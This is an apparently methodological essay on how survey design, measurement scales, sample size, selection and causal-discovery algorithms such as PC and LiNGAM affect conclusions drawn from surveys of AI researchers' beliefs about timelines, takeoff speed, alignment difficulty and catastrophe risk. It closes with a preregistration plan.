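The choice of scale can determine the result of a test. Suppose the log-odds of catastrophe in the first invented population are normally distributed, with a median of 5% and a standard deviation of 1.5, which gives a mean estimate of about 10%. The premises depend on the log-odds with a strength of .7, and everyone reports every belief exactly. Two premises are then independent if the analyst controls for log-odds, but have a partial correlation of .22 if the analyst controls for raw percentages. A reliability of .7 would distort the test by the same amount.

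The weakness of log-odds is that 0% becomes minus infinity. The analyst has to replace it with a small positive number, and 0.5% and 0.0001% are very far apart in log-odds. Nobody knows which is closer to what respondents meant. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace describes a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave probabilities in the form "1-in-X". Their extinction estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way.

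Grace doubts that this undermines the survey's median, since someone who means 0.0001% would naturally enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. But Grace would not be surprised if many of the 0% and 1% answers stood for tiny fractions of a percent. Such rounding would hardly affect a median or a mean, but it could dominate a correlation in log-odds.

Ranks avoid both problems, because people fall in the same order whether their answers are expressed as percentages or log-odds. In the example above, converting the ranks to a bell-shaped scale would restore the independence. But ranks cannot separate people who gave the same round number, and a large group at 5% may include people whose beliefs range from 3% to 8%. No scale is right for every respondent. People who multiply the probabilities of several stages reason on something close to a log scale, while others may add a few percentage points for each worrying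 argument. A link that appears on only one scale is therefore weak evidence that one belief influences another.

### Seventeen years or thirty-four

The wording of a question can shift the answers even when it asks for the same forecast. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, people who answered in years put a 50% chance of human-level AI 17 years away, compared with 34 years for people who answered in probabilities. Grace and colleagues also found later dates in 2016 and 2022 when people answered in probabilities. The gap was much larger between the questions about human-level AI and automating all occupations, although the two milestones are very similar. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for human-level AI and in 2116 for automating all occupations.

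Each person was randomly assigned a format, so the format is unrelated to their beliefs. Pooling the two groups adds variance to timelines that is unrelated to takeoff speed, alignment difficulty or catastrophe probability, which weakens the correlations between timelines and those beliefs. If the natural logarithm of the number of years has a standard deviation of 0.8 within each format, the gap between formats adds (ln 2 / 2)² ≈ 0.12 to a variance of 0.64, and a correlation of .5 with another belief shrinks to about .46.

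Pooling the formats has the opposite effect on two questions that both ask for dates, raising the correlation between them. Each person kept the same format, so people whose format led them to give later dates for human-level AI would tend to give later dates for other milestones too. If the dates differed between formats by a factor of two on both questions, and the spread was the same, two otherwise unrelated forecasts would correlate at about .16.

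An analyst can remove most of this distortion by ranking people within their own format, or by subtracting each format's average from the logarithm of the years. Both methods keep everyone in the sample, whereas using only one format would discard half the answers. They work if the format shifts everyone's answer by a similar proportion, which may not be true. For example, someone who gives human-level AI a 20% chance within 40 years has not named a date for a 50% chance, so that date has to be estimated from a fitted curve.

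### No test is safe for every population

There is a limit to how far a more flexible test can solve the problems of scale and curvature, as Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. Suppose a test of whether X and Y are independent given a continuous Z has a false alarm rate of at most 5% in every population where they are independent given Z. Then in any population where they are dependent given Z, the test detects the dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5% of the time.

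The difficulty arises because no two people have exactly the same value of a continuous variable. If Z is a person's timeline recorded with unlimited precision, its later decimal places could in principle contain enough information to explain the whole relationship between X and Y. This is implausible for timelines, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how smoothly X and Y vary with Z. The result holds for every sample size, even when answers must lie within a fixed range, as percentages do.

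Testing whether two answers are related is easier when nothing is held fixed. An analyst can shuffle one set of answers among the respondents many times and see how often a relationship as strong as the observed one appears by chance. This controls false alarms without assuming anything about the shape of the relationship, which is another reason to check first whether takeoff speed and alignment difficulty are related at all. Noise that is independent for each question cannot create a relationship in this test, but it can hide one. If both answers had a reliability of .4, a true correlation of .25 would shrink to .10, and a survey of 400 people would miss it about half the time.

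Shah and Peters note that the proof of their theorem needs a continuous control variable, Z. If Z has only two values, an analyst can test X and Y separately in each group and combine the results. Survey answers usually take few distinct values, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. But testing within groups only permits conclusions about people who gave the same answer, and those people may hold different beliefs.

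Every practical test therefore relies on assumptions about the population, as Fisher's z test does. Shah and Peters propose the generalised covariance measure, which lets the analyst predict X from Z and Y from Z with any regression method, including one that fits curves. The test multiplies each person's two residuals and checks whether the products average zero. Its false alarm rate is approximately right in large samples if the two regressions are accurate enough, so the analyst only has to judge how well each regression predicts. In the example with raw percentages, accurate curved regressions would remove the false link without the analyst having to choose the right scale.

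The test can still miss dependence that averages out, as when half of the respondents take an earlier AGI to mean a faster takeoff and the rest take it to mean a slower one. Testing the residuals for any kind of relationship would catch this, but it can also produce false positives. Suppose timelines and catastrophe estimates are independent once takeoff speed is fixed, but both vary more among people with extreme views on takeoff. The two residuals would then tend to be large for the same people, and the test would wrongly indicate dependence.

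## What do small samples and selected respondents do to the graph?

Among the 59 Summit attendees surveyed in February 2026, AGI dates and risk estimates correlated at r = −0.25. Fisher's test gives |z| = √56 × arctanh(.25) ≈ 1.91, or p ≈ .056. PC would therefore delete the link between timelines and risk at a 5% threshold and keep it at 10%. With three more respondents and the same correlation, PC would have kept the link at 5% too.

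The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.48 to +0.01, so the data fit a true value of −0.47 about as well as zero. PC doesn't use this interval, and it removes the direct link between two variables when the test result is not significant.

### How many respondents does a link need?

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a relationship that exists. For a partial correlation r with k controls, a 5% test has 80% power when the number of respondents is about

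n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(r)]² + 3 + k.

| True partial correlation | Respondents needed for 80% power, plus one per control | Power with 59 people and two controls | With 111 | With 236 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .1 | 783 | 11% | 18% | 33% |
| .2 | 194 | 32% | 55% | 87% |
| .3 | 85 | 62% | 89% | Over 99% |

The last three columns use the number of people in the Summit survey, the number in Field's survey, and the number expected to have answered all four kinds of question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. If the true correlation at the Summit is −0.25, a survey of 59 people had only a 48% chance of producing a statistically significant result.

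Low power removes links from the graph, among other effects. In the invented population with a shared disposition, the partial correlation between two answers given the other two is .25. Perfect tests would keep all six links, but a test of this partial correlation keeps each link about 47% of the time with 59 people and 75% with 111.

Tests with one control are more powerful because the partial correlation is .33, but with 59 people each still has a 27% chance of missing it. PC runs up to twelve of these tests, so at least one miss is likely. Suppose PC misses only the correlation between timelines and alignment difficulty with takeoff speed held fixed. It then deletes the link between those two beliefs and records takeoff speed as the separating set. Catastrophe probability is still linked to both beliefs and is not in the separating set, so PC makes it a collider, with an arrow from each.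 Meek's third rule then adds an arrow from takeoff speed. The finished graph has arrows from all three premises to catastrophe probability, even though no belief influences any other in the population.

If the test had missed the dependence between a different pair, the arrows could just as easily have pointed to alignment difficulty or timelines. An analyst who hoped to find people reasoning from premises would have no reason to doubt the first graph.

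### Thresholds and repeated tests

With 59 people, raising the threshold from 5% to 10% increases the chance that each link in the disposition example survives the test with two controls from 47% to about 59%. But it also makes false links more common: if four beliefs are completely unrelated, the chance that at least one of the six pairs looks related rises from 26% to 47%.

Most software treats the threshold as a search setting, so it does not correct for this repetition. Averin and colleagues add that the search is guaranteed to find the right graph in very large samples only if the threshold shrinks as the sample grows.

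The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With four beliefs there are 24 possible tests, so the threshold falls from 5% to about 0.2%. In a survey of 59 people, a partial correlation with two controls would then have to exceed .40 to be significant, instead of .26. Averin and colleagues consider this far too conservative for PC's long sequences of tests. For analysts who want explicit control, they suggest limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of false links among those kept, with a procedure that allows for tests that depend on each other. That is sensible for a survey with dozens of questions, but in a small survey about four beliefs, missed links are the bigger danger, and any such correction makes them more common.

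### Does the graph survive resampling?

Many researchers check a graph with the bootstrap. For the Summit survey, an analyst would draw 59 respondents at random from the original 59, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some people appear several times and others not at all. They would rerun the algorithm on this sample, repeat both steps many times and count how often each link appears. *Robot Pouring* (2025), a study of what causes spills when a robot pours, ran PC on 1,000 such samples and treated a link as stable if it appeared in more than half.

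The Summit link would narrowly fail that standard. The correlations in the resamples would scatter around −0.25, just short of the threshold, so the link would appear in about 48% of them. For a single pair of answers, this frequency adds little information beyond the p-value.

Bootstrapping also produces too many links. Banerjee, Andrews and Kummerfeld (2025) point out in *An extensive simulation study evaluating the interaction of resampling techniques* that repeated respondents add no new information, so a bootstrap sample carries only as much information as a sample about half its size. A test that counts every repeat as a new respondent overstates the evidence, and would link two unrelated beliefs in about 17% of resamples on average instead of 5%.

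If the test uses the smaller effective size, that figure returns to 5%, and the Summit link appears in a little under 20% of resamples. If the analyst instead draws 90% of the respondents without replacement, the link appears in roughly 31%.

Banerjee and colleagues simulated data from random graphs with 20 or 100 variables and found that no resampling method was best in every setting. The size-adjusted bootstrap did well in many settings, as did 90% subsampling with a heavier penalty on extra links. They tested two algorithms that score whole graphs, so the results may not apply to PC. However, bootstrapping reduces the effective sample size for any algorithm.

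Respondents who influence one another need to be resampled in groups. *CoLaDAG* (2026), a study of gut bacteria in mice, resampled whole mice instead of individual samples and found a more conservative set of stable links. The median link in its main graph appeared in only 45% of resamples. The study treats these frequencies as descriptions of stability, not error probabilities. The equivalent in an AI survey would be to resample whole laboratories or fellowship cohorts, whose members may have picked up their views together.

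Causal graphs can be unstable, as work in software engineering shows. Hulse, Eisty and Menzies (2025), in *Shaky Structures*, ran PC and three other algorithms on 23 datasets about software projects. In the graph for one release of a program called Ant, more lines of code led to more bugs, but in the graph for an earlier release, bugs led to more lines of code.

They measured the overlap between two graphs by dividing the number of arrows the graphs shared by the number that appeared in either. When they reran PC on random 90% subsamples, the average overlap was between .64 and .84, depending on the type of data. At those levels, two graphs with the same number of arrows would share 78% to 91% of them. Any two of these subsamples have most of their data in common, so graphs from two separate surveys would probably differ more.

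Changing PC's threshold had a larger effect, with average overlaps of .12 to .51. Those figures exaggerate the problem, because the thresholds went as high as .999, which nobody would use. But many of the sharpest changes came between .025 and .075, which includes the usual .05. Hulse and colleagues stress that they have not shown all causal graphs to be unstable. Most of their datasets also had about 20 variables, so errors could spread much further than in a graph of four beliefs.

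Stability across resamples also doesn't prove that a link is causal. In a large survey of the disposition population, all six links would appear in nearly every resample, even though none of them represents one belief influencing another.

### Answers missing by design

Because AI Impacts assigned questions at random in 2023, probably only about 20 people answered the same four questions in the same format. With 20 people and two controls, a partial correlation would have to be about .62 for a test to detect it 80% of the time.

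An analyst can use far more of the data by estimating each correlation from everyone who answered both questions. Suppose the different versions of each question are interchangeable, and the analyst wants to test whether timelines and catastrophe probability are related when takeoff speed is held fixed. About 1,630 people answered questions on both timelines and catastrophe, 830 on takeoff speed and catastrophe, and 540 on timelines and takeoff speed.

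It is hard to choose the sample size to give the test. If the beliefs were related as in the main invented example, the partial correlation would be about as precise as one from 890 people who had answered all three questions, which is better than using only the roughly 515 who did. But an analyst who entered 1,630 as the sample size would find a false link about 15% of the time instead of 5%, and one who entered all 2,778 respondents would find it about 27% of the time.

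Correlations computed from different groups of people can also contradict each other. If two beliefs each correlated at .7 with a third and at −.1 with each other, their partial correlation controlling for the third would be −1.16, which is impossible. Such contradictions are unlikely with hundreds of people per pair of beliefs, but they become a real risk if the analyst requires identical wording, which shrinks the groups.

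Imputation fills in missing answers with estimates. The crudest version uses the average answer to each question, which would shrink a true correlation of .5 between takeoff speed and alignment difficulty to about .19. Multiple imputation is much better. It fills each gap with several plausible values based on the person's other answers, analyses each completed dataset and combines the results, so that the final uncertainty includes uncertainty about the missing answers. It suits this survey because the questions each person saw were chosen at random.

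Each respondent saw at most one of the three questions on takeoff speed, so no method can recover from the responses how those three answers correlate. Any estimate of the correlations comes from the assumptions of the imputation model.

Some data were also not missing at random. Grace and colleagues discarded forecasts from 206 people who had given a milestone a lower probability by a later date, which is impossible. They also recorded answers such as "never" as 100 million years. Their results were insensitive to that number, but in an ordinary correlation of raw years, a few such answers would outweigh all the others.

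### When beliefs decide who answers

Restricting a survey to certain people has the same effect as holding a variable fixed. Everyone in the Summit survey attended the Summit, and if people's beliefs influence whether they attend, attendance is a collider.

Suppose two beliefs are independent and normally distributed in a large invented community, and only people whose two scores add up to more than the median join the sample. Anyone who joins with a low score on one belief must have a high score on the other. Selection cuts the variance of the sum to 36% of its original value and leaves the variance of the difference unchanged, so the correlation in the sample is

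(.36 − 1) / (.36 + 1) ≈ −.47.

If only the top tenth joins, the correlation between the two beliefs among those who join is −.71. If the upper half joins and the two beliefs account for only half of the variance in what decides who joins, the correlation is −.19. A larger sample drawn in the same way would have the same bias.

Selection can also remove arrows from a graph. If the survey in the main invented example included only people with above-median catastrophe estimates, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty would correlate at −.15 instead of zero. With perfect tests, PC would add a link between them and draw no arrows in the graph.

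Commenters on the Summit results raised several versions of this concern. One argued that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to see AI safety as pressing, and so less likely to become leaders in the field. The same commenter added that people who worry about present-day harms but don't expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend.

If the Summit selects for both short timelines and high risk estimates, these beliefs will be less closely related in the survey than in the wider community. Under the upper-half rule above, a true correlation of .64 between sooner AGI and higher risk would appear as .25. The weak Summit correlation is therefore poor evidence against Kokotajlo's view that the two should be heavily correlated. But nobody knows how strong the selection was, and invitations surely depended on much besides these two beliefs.

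Selection on timelines alone would also weaken the correlation. If the standard deviation of attendees' timelines were half that of the wider community, a correlation of .5 would fall to about .28. A regression would still correctly estimate the average difference in risk for each year of difference in timelines, but PC tests correlations and would miss the link more often.

Another commenter objected that the organisers had invited people who largely shared one cluster of views and recommended memos that promoted one of the priorities the survey asked about. An organiser accepted the first point as fair for an event about existential risk, but thought the memos had less influence than the commenter implied. Many attendees would have considered these questions beforehand, and many probably answered before reading the memos. Shared reading would be a common cause of people's answers, not a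 form of selection. The memos concerned how to allocate resources, so they probably had little effect on the correlation between AGI dates and risk.

The published data also exclude attendees who did not agree to share their answers. If people with unusual combinations of views were more reluctant to share, the correlation among the 59 would differ from the correlation among all attendees.

AI Impacts' survey has less of this problem, partly because its invitations were neutral. Grace and colleagues also compared random samples of 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Most of the demographic traits they checked had no significant association with respondents' views on when HLMI would arrive or how it would turn out. These checks are reassuring but indirect, because the beliefs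 of the 85% who did not respond are still unknown.

FCI also allows for selection, but it cannot reconstruct the answers of people who did not take the survey. Allowing for selection adds another possible explanation for each link.

### Pooling professional groups

Pooling professions can create correlations, just as pooling regions can. In Field's survey, safety researchers gave an average rating of 1.57 out of 5 to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The averages for the statement that we can always turn AIs off were 1.29, 2.93 and 2.71. Even if these two ratings were unrelated within every group, they would correlate in the pooled sample, because safety researchers rate both statements much lower than the other groups do.

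The published figures allow an estimate of how much this matters. Safety researchers were about 9% of the sample, and all their averages are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that there were seven of them. The differences between groups would by themselves produce a correlation of about .16 between the two ratings. This estimate leaves out the 8% of respondents in other jobs, because Field does not report their averages. The figure is smaller for every other pair of the five statements in Field's network.

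Pooling alone therefore cannot explain Field's edges, since each needed a correlation of at least .25. It could still have raised some pairs' correlations to that threshold. For the two statements above, a correlation of only .11 within each group would have been enough.

The result also depends on whom the researcher emails. If the group averages stayed the same and the two ratings were uncorrelated within each group, surveying equal numbers of safety researchers and academics would produce a correlation of about .35 between the ratings, and Field's diagram would show an edge.

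Subtracting each group's average before calculating the correlations is the right correction if working in a profession shapes people's beliefs, because profession is then a common cause of their answers. But people who already think the risks are serious have more reason to become safety researchers. If beliefs determine profession, profession is a collider, and controlling for it biases the correlations. In the invented community with two independent beliefs, suppose the upper half become safety researchers and the lower half do not. The beliefs then correlate at −.47 within each group, while their correlation in the pooled sample is zero, which is correct.

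Field split the sample by profession partly to reduce selection bias. Both processes probably occur among AI researchers. If so, neither the pooled correlation nor the within-group correlation isolates the influence of one belief on another.

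## What extra questions or assumptions can recover more from one survey?

In the main invented example, perfect tests left one link without an arrow, and a shared disposition left every link unexplained. A larger sample fixes neither problem. A researcher designing a new survey can learn more by asking about more than the four beliefs, or by assuming more about how the answers arise.

### Facts that came before the beliefs

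If a survey asks about field of training, the analyst can rule out in advance any arrow from the four beliefs to that answer, because a person's current beliefs cannot change what they studied at university. Huber lists the timing of events, along with theory and earlier findings, as outside information that can narrow down a Markov equivalence class.

One such fact can show whether timelines (S) influence takeoff speed (F) or the reverse, which PC could not determine in the main invented example. Suppose the survey also records whether people trained in machine learning (M). Suppose too that this training makes them expect AGI sooner, with a strength of 0.4, and affects their other beliefs only through timelines.

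- If timelines influence takeoff speed, the graph is M → S → F. Training and takeoff speed correlate at .4 × .5 = .2, and become independent once timelines are fixed.
- If takeoff speed influences timelines, the graph is M → S ← F. Training and takeoff speed are unrelated until timelines are fixed.

The first pattern is the true one here. No arrow can enter M, so the link between training and timelines must be M → S. Meek's first rule then gives S → F. A survey of 236 people would usually detect the correlation of .2.

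The same pattern rules out a hidden common cause of timelines and takeoff speed. If a hidden disposition produced all of their correlation, training would be unrelated to takeoff speed. If it produced only part, training and takeoff speed would still be dependent among respondents with the same timelines. The Y structure needed two unrelated causes to rule this out, but one is enough if the analyst knows that it came before both beliefs.

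However, training in machine learning probably also affects views on takeoff speed directly. Training would then stay linked to each belief, and the link between the two beliefs would stay undirected.

Earlier beliefs may also influence the year in which someone first encountered AI safety arguments. A person who expected AGI soon in 2015 may have gone looking for those arguments in 2016, and probably still expects AGI soon. The analyst could not then attribute the correlation between that year and current timelines to the arguments. If earlier views on takeoff also prompted the search, the year would be correlated with both current timelines and current takeoff views, and the analyst could not use it to orient the edge between them.

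### Arrows from theory

Researchers can use theory to choose the direction of causal arrows when a survey's timing can't establish it. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, chose all their causal arrows in advance and registered the analysis. In April and May 2021 they surveyed 3,524 US adults, using quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and region, and 425 students who had just taken a graduate AI course, most of whom worked in technology.

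Respondents first answered questions about four cultural values: individualism, egalitarianism, general risk aversion and techno-scepticism. The survey mentioned AI only afterwards, so that thinking about AI could not affect those answers. Respondents then said how much AI would benefit them and society, and whether they supported using AI, managing it carefully and having the government regulate it.

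In the model, values and demographic traits influence perceived benefit, and all of these influence support. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assumed that no influence runs the other way, arguing that values are broad and AI was too small a part of public debate to change them. The student sample was too small for the model, so they fitted it only to the general public sample.

The model explained 47% of the variance in support for using AI, 24% for careful management and 20% for regulation. More individualistic people tended to support using AI more, and more techno-sceptical people tended to support it less. Perceived benefit strongly predicted support for using AI but was much more weakly related to support for governing it.

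Refitting the model without the 20 arrows from values to the five AI answers reduced the explained variance in support for regulation from 20% to 8%, and in perceived personal benefit from 27% to 13%. The comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit, fell from .90 to .82.

This is good evidence that values predict attitudes to AI better than demographic traits alone, but it doesn't establish the direction of causation. The model has all six possible arrows from the two perceived benefits to the three kinds of support, and it lets the answers within each group correlate freely, so reversing those six arrows would give exactly the same fit. People may decide they like AI and then credit it with benefits. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge that equivalent models can produce the same correlations and rest their case mainly on theory.

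Theory is less help in ordering the four AI beliefs, because their order is in dispute. An analyst who assumes that catastrophe probability comes last has ruled out bottom-line inference without testing it. The questions about values are more useful. Risk aversion and techno-scepticism are plausible parts of a shared disposition, and an analyst can control for them, at least roughly, if a survey measures them. Some items would need rewording, though. For example, the techno-scepticism item "I am worried about where all this technology is leading" is nearly a question about AI.

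### Arrows from the shape of the answers

If influences are linear and the data are Gaussian, the data look the same whichever of two correlated beliefs causes the other. *Discovery of non-gaussian linear causal models using ICA* (Shimizu, Hyvärinen and colleagues, 2012) showed that the direction can be recovered if the other influences on each variable are not Gaussian. The method is called LiNGAM, for linear non-Gaussian acyclic model.

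In a small invented example, each person's timeline score is +1 or −1. Their takeoff score is the timeline score plus a separate influence, which is also +1 or −1, so it can be 2, 0 or −2. All four combinations of timeline score and influence are equally common.

If we predict takeoff from timelines, the residual is the separate influence, which is independent of timelines. In the reverse direction, the best line predicts timelines as half the takeoff score, which is exactly right for everyone at 2 or −2 and wrong by 1 for everyone at 0. This residual is uncorrelated with takeoff but not independent of it, because its size depends on the takeoff score. *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023) explains that when the data are non-Gaussian, the residual and the predictor are independent only in the correct causal direction.

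LiNGAM extends this to many variables. It uses independent component analysis to separate the answers into independent sources, then looks for an order in which each variable depends only on earlier ones. If the main invented example had non-Gaussian influences, LiNGAM could orient the link that PC left undirected. In simulations by Shimizu and colleagues, LiNGAM often failed with small samples but worked almost perfectly with large ones.

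The original method assumes no hidden common causes, so it cannot test for a shared disposition such as pessimism. *Differentiable Causal Discovery of Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Models Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) relaxes this assumption. On data from the General Social Survey, its method found 82% of the links in the reference graph and no false ones. But it requires a "bow-free" graph, in which no pair of variables has both a direct influence and a hidden common cause. This condition would fail if pessimism affected people's beliefs about both takeoff speed and catastrophe, and their beliefs about takeoff speed also directly influenced their beliefs about catastrophe.

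Percentages cause a more basic problem, because a bounded scale can create skew that has nothing to do with how people reason. *Exploring Causality between TV Viewing and Weight Change* describes a simple statistic for two standardised variables, x and y, that both have positive skew and correlate at r:

T = r × [E(x²y) − E(xy²)].

If x causes y linearly, T = skew(x) × (r² − r³), which is positive when r is positive. If y causes x, T is negative.

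Suppose people infer the probability of catastrophe from how hard they think alignment is, with a strength of 0.5, and both beliefs are Gaussian when the probability is in log-odds. T is then zero, which correctly gives no direction. Now suppose the survey records the probability as a percentage, with a median of 5% and the same standard deviation in log-odds as in the earlier example (1.5). Most answers are near zero and a few are very high, so the skewness is about 2.4. With catastrophe as x, T becomes about 0.23, and the choice of scale alone would lead the analyst to conclude that people are doing bottom-line inference, with their probability of catastrophe influencing their beliefs about alignment.

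Researchers have used skew in questionnaire scores to infer which variable causes which. *Risk perception and gratitude mediate the negative relationship* analysed satisfaction with the management of Covid-19, perceived risk, gratitude and anxiety. Satisfaction had the most skewed scores, which the paper took as a sign that it caused the other three. Checks on the residuals mostly supported this. But *Overfactoring in rating scale data* points out that rating scales are bounded and that answers become skewed when they concentrate near one end. If the top of the scale kept satisfied respondents from giving higher scores, that alone could explain the skew, and it could distort the residuals too.

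Skew can also lead methods that ignore it to infer the wrong causal direction. In an example from *Skewness-Robust Causal Discovery in Location-Scale Noise Models* (2025), a method that assumed normal noise made this mistake, while one that modelled the skew got the direction right.

An arrow between AI beliefs that changes when the analyst switches from percentages to log-odds should be given no weight. Pooling different kinds of respondent adds another assumption. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026) applied a version of LiNGAM to attitudes in Germany and Japan that lets the strength of each influence differ between countries but requires the same causal order in both. Because of that requirement, the method could not detect if safety researchers reason from premises to a conclusion while academics reason from the conclusion back to premises, or the reverse.

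Shimizu and colleagues recommend checking whether the estimated sources are independent and whether the variables fit into a causal order. Passing both checks makes the graph more credible, but Shimizu and colleagues say only experiments can verify it.

### Instruments

An instrument is a variable that lets an analyst measure the effect of one belief on another. It has to change the first belief, affect the second only through the first, and have no common cause with the second. Woodward's conditions for an intervention are similar, but they also require the intervention to override everything else that shapes the first belief.

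Huber's example of an instrument is a randomly sent invitation to a training course, which can affect earnings only by getting people to attend. A survey could similarly show a randomly chosen half of its respondents a short text about takeoff speed. Instruments work even if a shared disposition affects both beliefs being studied, because randomisation makes seeing the text unrelated to that disposition.

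Suppose that in the main invented example, the text raises people's expected takeoff speed by 0.3 standard deviations and their catastrophe estimates by 0.12. The estimated effect of takeoff speed is then 0.12 / 0.3 = 0.4, which is correct. Detecting a difference of 0.12 with 80% power would take about 2,200 people.

Suppose the text also frightens readers slightly, which adds 0.05 to their catastrophe estimates without changing their takeoff beliefs. The estimated effect becomes 0.17 / 0.3 ≈ 0.57. If the text had changed takeoff beliefs by only 0.1, the estimate would be (0.04 + 0.05) / 0.1 = 0.9. A small violation biases the estimate more when the instrument changes the first belief less.

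Good instruments for AI beliefs are hard to find because attempts to change one belief usually change several, as Eronen warned. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested an AI tool that uses personalised scenarios to make distant policy risks feel close. In one of its two studies, the tool increased the share of people choosing the top of the scale by 7 to 11 percentage points on each of the seven attitude questions. Because it affected all seven attitudes, the tool can't serve as an instrument for any one of them.

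A random change of wording can fail as an instrument because it may change people's answers without changing their beliefs. For example, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of two formats for timelines, and the formats produced very different dates. But both groups may have held the same beliefs about timelines. If so, they could give the same catastrophe estimates even if those beliefs strongly influence the estimates.

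A difference in catastrophe estimates would be more interesting. It might mean that people treat the date they just wrote down as their view and adjust later answers to match, or that filling in several probabilities changes how they fill in the next one. Analysts could look for such a difference in the published data, but it would not show how people formed their beliefs before the survey.

### Questions about other dangers

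Researchers can also look for a disposition by asking about dangers that have little to do with AI. Heninger thought it would be interesting to see whether people who are pessimistic in one field are pessimistic in others, and suggested public health as a good place to check.

Natural pandemics and volcanic eruptions are better dangers to ask about than engineered pandemics or climate change. Someone who worries about AI has a good reason to worry about engineered pandemics, since AI might help make them, and someone who expects AI to transform science may expect it to solve climate change. The questions should preferably cover the next few years, before AI could change the odds much.

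A positive correlation between these answers and the AI answers would suggest that something general affects both. It could be pessimism, but some people give high percentages to everything. A question about a hopeful event, such as the eradication of malaria, would help separate the two explanations. Pessimists should give it a low probability, and people who favour high numbers should give it a high one.

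With two comparison questions, researchers can also estimate how much of the correlation between AI answers a general outlook explains. In the invented population with a shared disposition, any two AI answers correlate at .5. Suppose estimates for a natural pandemic and a volcanic eruption correlate at .4 with each other and at .2 with every AI answer. If only a single general outlook connects the comparison answers to each other and to the AI answers, it accounts for .2² / .4 = .1 of the correlation between two AI answers. The other .4 must have another source. For the outlook to explain the whole .5, the AI answers would have to correlate with the comparison answers at √(.5 × .4) ≈ .45.

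A null result in a large survey would be evidence against general pessimism but not against every shared disposition. People could still have an outlook specific to AI, or pick up a set of AI beliefs from one community. Noise in the comparison answers could also hide a modest correlation.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked their respondents to weigh the risks and benefits of genetically modified food, nuclear power, coal, vaccines and synthetic biology. In their survey, egalitarian and risk-averse people tended to support AI more, although they note that such people are traditionally more sceptical of new technologies. This suggests that the American public's attitudes to AI in 2021 did not just reflect general caution. But those attitudes were about uses such as self-driving cars, and forecasts of catastrophe may depend more on a person's general outlook.

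### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

An analyst who can't measure a disposition can still calculate how strong it would have to be to explain a result. Suppose two beliefs have a partial correlation of .25 after controlling for the other two. If a disposition that influences both beliefs correlates at .5 with each, given the same controls, then also controlling for the disposition would reduce the partial correlation to zero, because its numerator would be .25 − .5 × .5 = 0.

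This happens in the invented population with a shared disposition, where the disposition correlates at .5 with each answer when two other answers are held fixed.

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, give a formal version for regression. Let D be the supposed cause, Y the supposed effect, X the controls and Z the hidden cause. The bias in the estimated effect of D has the size

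√[R²(Y,Z | D,X) × R²(D,Z | X) / (1 − R²(D,Z | X))] × (residual SD of Y) / (residual SD of D).

R²(D,Z | X) is the share of the variance remaining in D after controlling for X that Z explains. R²(Y,Z | D,X) is the share of the variance remaining in Y after controlling for D and X that Z explains. In the example, these shares are .25 and .20, which makes the bias equal to the whole estimate.

Their *robustness value* reduces this to one number, the share that Z would have to explain of both residual variances to bring the estimate to zero. With f² = r² / (1 − r²), where r is the partial correlation, it is

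½ × [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²].

For r = .25 the robustness value is about 23%. In a survey of 236 people, a hidden cause Z that explained about 12% of the remaining variance in both D and Y would be enough to make the result non-significant at the 5% level. If Z explained everything about Y that D and the controls do not, it would need to explain only 6% of the remaining variance in D to reduce the estimate to zero. In *sensemakr*, a guide to their software, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett add that these figures also apply to several hidden causes acting together, even if their effects are nonlinear.

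*Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) bounds the correlation between residuals by a similar product, without assuming linear relationships. The same reasoning can therefore be used with the flexible independence tests that suit survey answers.

The hard part is deciding whether 23% is a lot. To judge this, Cinelli and Hazlett compare the hidden cause with variables the survey measured. Their example is a study of whether refugees from Darfur who had been injured in attacks were more in favour of peace. Because the attackers singled out women for sexual violence but otherwise struck villages indiscriminately, one could argue that no hidden cause predicted injury within a village as strongly as gender did. They warn that the hidden cause also distorts estimates of how much a measured variable explains, so they provide formal bounds instead of using those estimates directly.

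Nobody can make such a confident argument about AI beliefs. An analyst could report that a disposition would have to be, say, twice as strongly related to both beliefs as profession is, but a community's shared outlook might easily be that strongly related to them. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) repeats the general caution that measured variables need not be informative about unmeasured ones. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes how to make good use of such knowledge as an open problem.

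The robustness value also depends only on the partial correlation, so it is the same whether takeoff speed influences catastrophe probability or the reverse. It assumes the controls are appropriate. If one of them is a collider, the value measures the robustness of a spurious link.

### A plan to register before collecting data

All these methods leave choices that can change the graph, and an analyst who makes them after seeing the answers can drift towards a preferred result. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026), which works through a personality questionnaire, lists several that come up before any algorithm runs, including how to treat missing answers, reverse-worded statements and demographic variables. For the four AI beliefs, a short plan could commit the researchers to the following:

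1. *Respondents.* State whom the survey will invite, which professional groups it will compare, and the smallest partial correlation it should detect, and set the sample size accordingly.
2. *Questions.* Ask everyone the same two or more questions about each belief, with definitions of AGI and catastrophe. Put the questions on values and other dangers before any mention of AI.
3. *Coding.* Choose the main scale for probabilities, the value that replaces 0%, and the treatment of "never" and missing answers. Name one alternative scale and report both sets of results.
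4. *Forbidden arrows.* List every arrow that timing rules out, with the reason. Leave the order of the four beliefs open.
5. *First test.* Check whether takeoff speed and alignment difficulty correlate at all, and write down in advance what a positive, negative or null result would mean for each explanation.
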